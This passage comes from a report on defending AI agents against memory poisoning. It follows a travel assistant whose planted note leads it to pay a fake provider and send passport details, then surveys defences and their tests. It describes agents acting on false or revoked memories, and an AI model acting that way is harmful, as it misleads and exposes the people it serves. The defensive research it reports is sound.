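A second score flags memories that contradict others on similar subjects. The method combines the two scores, ranks all the memories by the result and deletes those at the top.

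A defense that deletes the top-ranked memories was tested against MINJA, an attack that plants false worked examples in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. On GPT-4o, the defense cut the attack's success rate from 70 percent to zero for a question-answering agent and from 83.3 percent to zero for a reasoning agent. Deleting the same number of memories at random didn't help. The defense was weakest for question answering on DeepSeek, where 10 percent of attacks still succeeded.

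The influence score can fail when a memory has copies. If both the March note and the later summary recommend ABC, leaving out either one changes nothing because the assistant still finds the other, so both score zero. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this score may work less well when several memories support the same harm, which is one reason they added the second score. An investigator could also leave out groups of memories, but ten retrieved memories form 1,023 possible groups, and each needs its own replay. The replays also have to run in a simulated environment, or the assistant might pay ABC again.

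If the employer already knows that a source is bad, it can remove everything that came from it. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared this approach with six other recovery procedures on a store containing 30 malicious entries. If *e* is the share of poison removed, *u* the share of useful memory kept and *r* the resistance to the poison's return, the score is

recovery = *r* × 2*eu*/(*e* + *u*)

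Doing nothing scores zero because *e* = 0, and wiping the store scores zero because *u* = 0. Removing entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Like every other automatic procedure that didn't destroy the store, it failed on instructions embedded in otherwise genuine memories from trusted sources. For example, a note from the employee might correctly name her preferred hotel and also contain the claim about ABC. Munirathinam sets such entries aside for a person to review. He built the benchmark himself, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

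### Tracing what came from it

A memory system can trace derived entries only if it recorded their sources when it created them. According to *Always-On Agents*, systems that condense their memory into lossy summaries destroy the links that a later clean-up would follow.

The safest rule is to record everything in the model's context when it wrote an entry as a parent of that entry. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes LinEra, a system for erasing private data that uses this rule. LinEra encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its parents, so destroying the key of an original message makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. In the largest test, an attacker who held all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion, and none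 with LinEra.

The rule also removes many harmless memories. If each message has probability *p* of deletion and a summary draws on *f* messages, the summary is kept with probability (1 − *p*)*ᶠ*. Deleting 1 percent of messages should therefore remove about 4 percent of summaries that draw on four messages and 63 percent of those that draw on 100. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 3.8 percent for four-message summaries and 73.0 percent for summaries of whole conversations, which often drew on more than 100 messages. Answers based on the shorter summaries were also better.

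Even more could be lost if the harness loads a poisoned note at the start of every conversation. Under this rule, everything the assistant has written since March would count as derived from the note. Tracing would then preserve little more than restoring a backup from February would.

*Forget the Lineage* also includes a less cautious rule that records only the three context items most similar to the new entry. This would spare more harmless memories, but the entry could contain a detail from an item the rule left out.

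*Stashbird* (2026) keeps a fact as long as at least one remaining conversation supports it. This preserves a hotel address that the assistant learned twice, but it would also preserve the claim about ABC if the attacker had published it on two pages and the employer knew of only one.

None of these methods can act on a claim once it has left the memory system. LinEra can make the summary unreadable but can't change the shared contact list. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliable removal of derived entries as an open question even within the memory system. Saleh and colleagues found no recoverable codes after removing or rebuilding every affected summary, but their benchmark had a complete record of each summary's sources.

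### Restoring a clean version

Removing a false entry works well when testers already know which one it is. In *MemPoison*, more than 90 percent of poisoned answers still recovered when testers deleted the entry from the store itself and searched again.

Agents do much worse when they have to find the false entry themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair their memory without any hint about what was wrong. They used 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3 percent of successfully poisoned cases but kept all the necessary genuine memories in only 62.5 percent. They did both in 56.1 percent.

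The results depended heavily on the combination of agent, model and memory system. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93 percent of its poisoned cases and Hermes only 24 percent. An employer therefore can't judge how well an assistant will recover just by knowing which model or memory system it uses. The repair began right after the poisoning, before the agent had used the false entry in any later task, so the test left out copies such as the record of the April payment.

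The employer might prefer to correct the memory by adding an entry that says ABC is not an approved provider. Some memory systems keep the old entry as history and mark it invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agents then stop using the old entry. They gave five memory systems an old company rule and its replacement, and asked nine models to choose an action.

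Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with its default filter switched off both returned the old rule as well as the new one. Both always ranked the old rule first, and the agents took the unsafe action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2 percent, because the text didn't show which rule was outdated. Filtering out entries marked as outdated before the model could read them reduced it to zero.

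The filter depends on the mark, which the systems often failed to add. When they had to work out from ordinary text that one rule had replaced another, Graphiti marked the old rule in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. Zep also hid the mark, so applications couldn't filter by it. Checking the source would not help, because both rules came from the company.

If nobody can tell whether a memory entry is false, the system could reduce the entry's influence without deleting it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes a repair method called DREAM, which uses weak cues to expose suspicious entries, then gradually weakens those entries and reinforces the genuine ones.

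Rebuilding the lost summaries requires the original messages and one model call for each affected conversation or group of messages in LinEra. The employer should rebuild only after it has withdrawn every suspect entry, or the assistant could copy the claim about ABC from an old summary into a new one.

### Revoking authority and reviewing actions

Cleaning the memory leaves ABC saved as a payee in the payment service, so the employer also has to delete that entry, withdraw any permission the assistant obtained for the booking and cancel scheduled jobs that use the false contact. It should do this before repairing the memory, because another assistant could pay ABC in the meantime.

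The employer then has to find out what else the false note influenced. It could list every payment, message and file that an assistant produced with the note, or an entry derived from it, in context. The list would include many harmless items, especially if the harness always loaded the note. A reviewer could start with those that name ABC or use its address, but the note may have influenced others less directly, such as by leading an assistant to reject a genuine booking agency.

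Each affected action needs its own remedy. The employer can try to recover the $400 and can correct the contact list, but it can't recall passport details that the assistant sent to ABC. Colleagues who received the recommendation also need a warning, since some may have written the number down.

### AgentWard's five layers

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, attempt to protect an agent throughout its operation. Their design has five layers:

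1. Foundation scan checks the agent's skills, plugins, settings and software packages before work begins.
2. Input sanitisation checks messages, web pages and tool results before they influence the agent.
3. Cognition protection checks changes to memory and other stored state.
4. Decision alignment compares a proposed action with the user's request.
5. Execution control restricts or blocks the action itself.

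The layers share a record of warnings. If the second layer flags a web page as suspicious but can't confirm an attack, the third can block the page's content from being saved and the fifth can limit the agent's tools. The design also stores known attack patterns, so an attack caught by a later layer can help the earlier layers detect the next one.

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype for OpenClaw and describe two attacks it is meant to stop, one through a malicious skill and one through instructions on a web page. They report no success rates, false alarms or delays, so the work shows how the layers could fit together but not how well they protect an agent.

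The false note about ABC would probably be hard for the prototype to catch. Its input check looks for signs of injected instructions, but the attacker's page could state the claim as an ordinary fact. Its execution check looks for dangerous commands, and a $400 payment to a travel company doesn't resemble one. The prototype keeps separate warnings for each conversation, so a warning from March would be missing in April unless the software had stored it with the note. The design mentions restoring an earlier state, but the prototype's listed functions do not include it.

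### What the guidance specifies

Official and industry guidance names these risks more often than it specifies controls for them. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for agentic applications includes memory and context poisoning, and MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. Such lists help companies describe attacks consistently, but a control has to be more specific. For example, an auditor could test a rule that any memory entry derived from a web page must keep the page's address and may not authorise a payment.

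*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes memory poisoning and warns that an agent may keep acting on false information long after the source has gone. Its controls are mostly general: sandboxes, limited permissions, injection detectors, audit logs and human approval. It doesn't specify what to record with a memory entry, how long to keep it or how to remove what the agent derived from it.

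According to the same brief, several standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are still relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on, but NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first released in 2014, was not designed for what current agents can do. NIST has since asked for information on agent security, an early step that is well short of a standard an employer could apply. Anthropic sent a response in March 2026.

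Specific controls need testing too. Munirathinam used the detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard as one of his recovery procedures, and they scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. The detectors look for injected instructions and leaked secrets, but the test used plausible false statements, so the low score is weak evidence of how well the tool does its intended job.

### What combined protection costs

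More checks cause more false alarms. Suppose each of five layers wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless steps, independently of the others. A 20-step task then passes through 100 checks and finishes without interruption only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real checks would often stop the same steps, so there would be fewer interruptions, but an employer still needs to measure the false alarm rate of all the layers together.

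The delay depends on the kind of check. Software can compare a payee with a supplier list in milliseconds. Having a language model review an action requires another model call. If each call takes two seconds, reviewing every step of a 30-step task adds a minute.

Recovery also conflicts with privacy. Rebuilding a summary from March requires the original messages, which would have been deleted by May under a short retention period. LinEra can erase private data thoroughly, but using it on the false note too early would destroy evidence that the investigators need. They would have to finish their work first or keep a separate copy under tight control.

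Stricter memory rules also have a drawback. Dash and colleagues found that the looser rules that make agents easier to poison also help them with long tasks.

Asking a person to approve each entry avoids some of these losses but takes up the person's time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests without reading them, which creates only an illusion of oversight. *memorywire* can learn which kinds of entry a reviewer always approves and then allow them automatically. That would reduce the work, but an attacker could word a false claim to resemble those entries.

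### Reducing what needs protection

An employer could avoid many of these costs by giving the agent less to remember and less power to act. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposed rule that would allow an agent no more than two of three abilities at once: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with the outside world. The reason for the limit is that an agent with all three can leak private data to an attacker.

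The travel assistant needs all three to search the web and book a hotel with the employee's passport number. The employer could divide the work between two agents, much as CaMeL divides it between two models. One would search the web without access to private data and return only a hotel name, date and price. The other would hold the passport number and book through an approved supplier.

Removing persistent memory would stop the note about ABC from reaching the April conversation. The employee could enter lasting needs, such as a wheelchair-accessible room, in a profile that the assistant can read but not change, so the employer would lose only what the assistant learns on its own. False claims in shared files and attacks split across conversations would remain.

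Short-lived agents leave fewer permissions behind. If the employer starts a new agent for each trip and closes its accounts afterwards, an attacker can't use the old permissions in June. This approach works less well for recurring tasks. The Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day, which would need the same permissions again each morning.

The employer could also limit the assistant to actions it can reverse, such as refundable bookings and payments held for an hour. Refundable tickets often cost more, and an hour's delay could lose the last seat on a flight. Sending a passport number can't be reversed, so the employee would have to enter it on the hotel's website herself.
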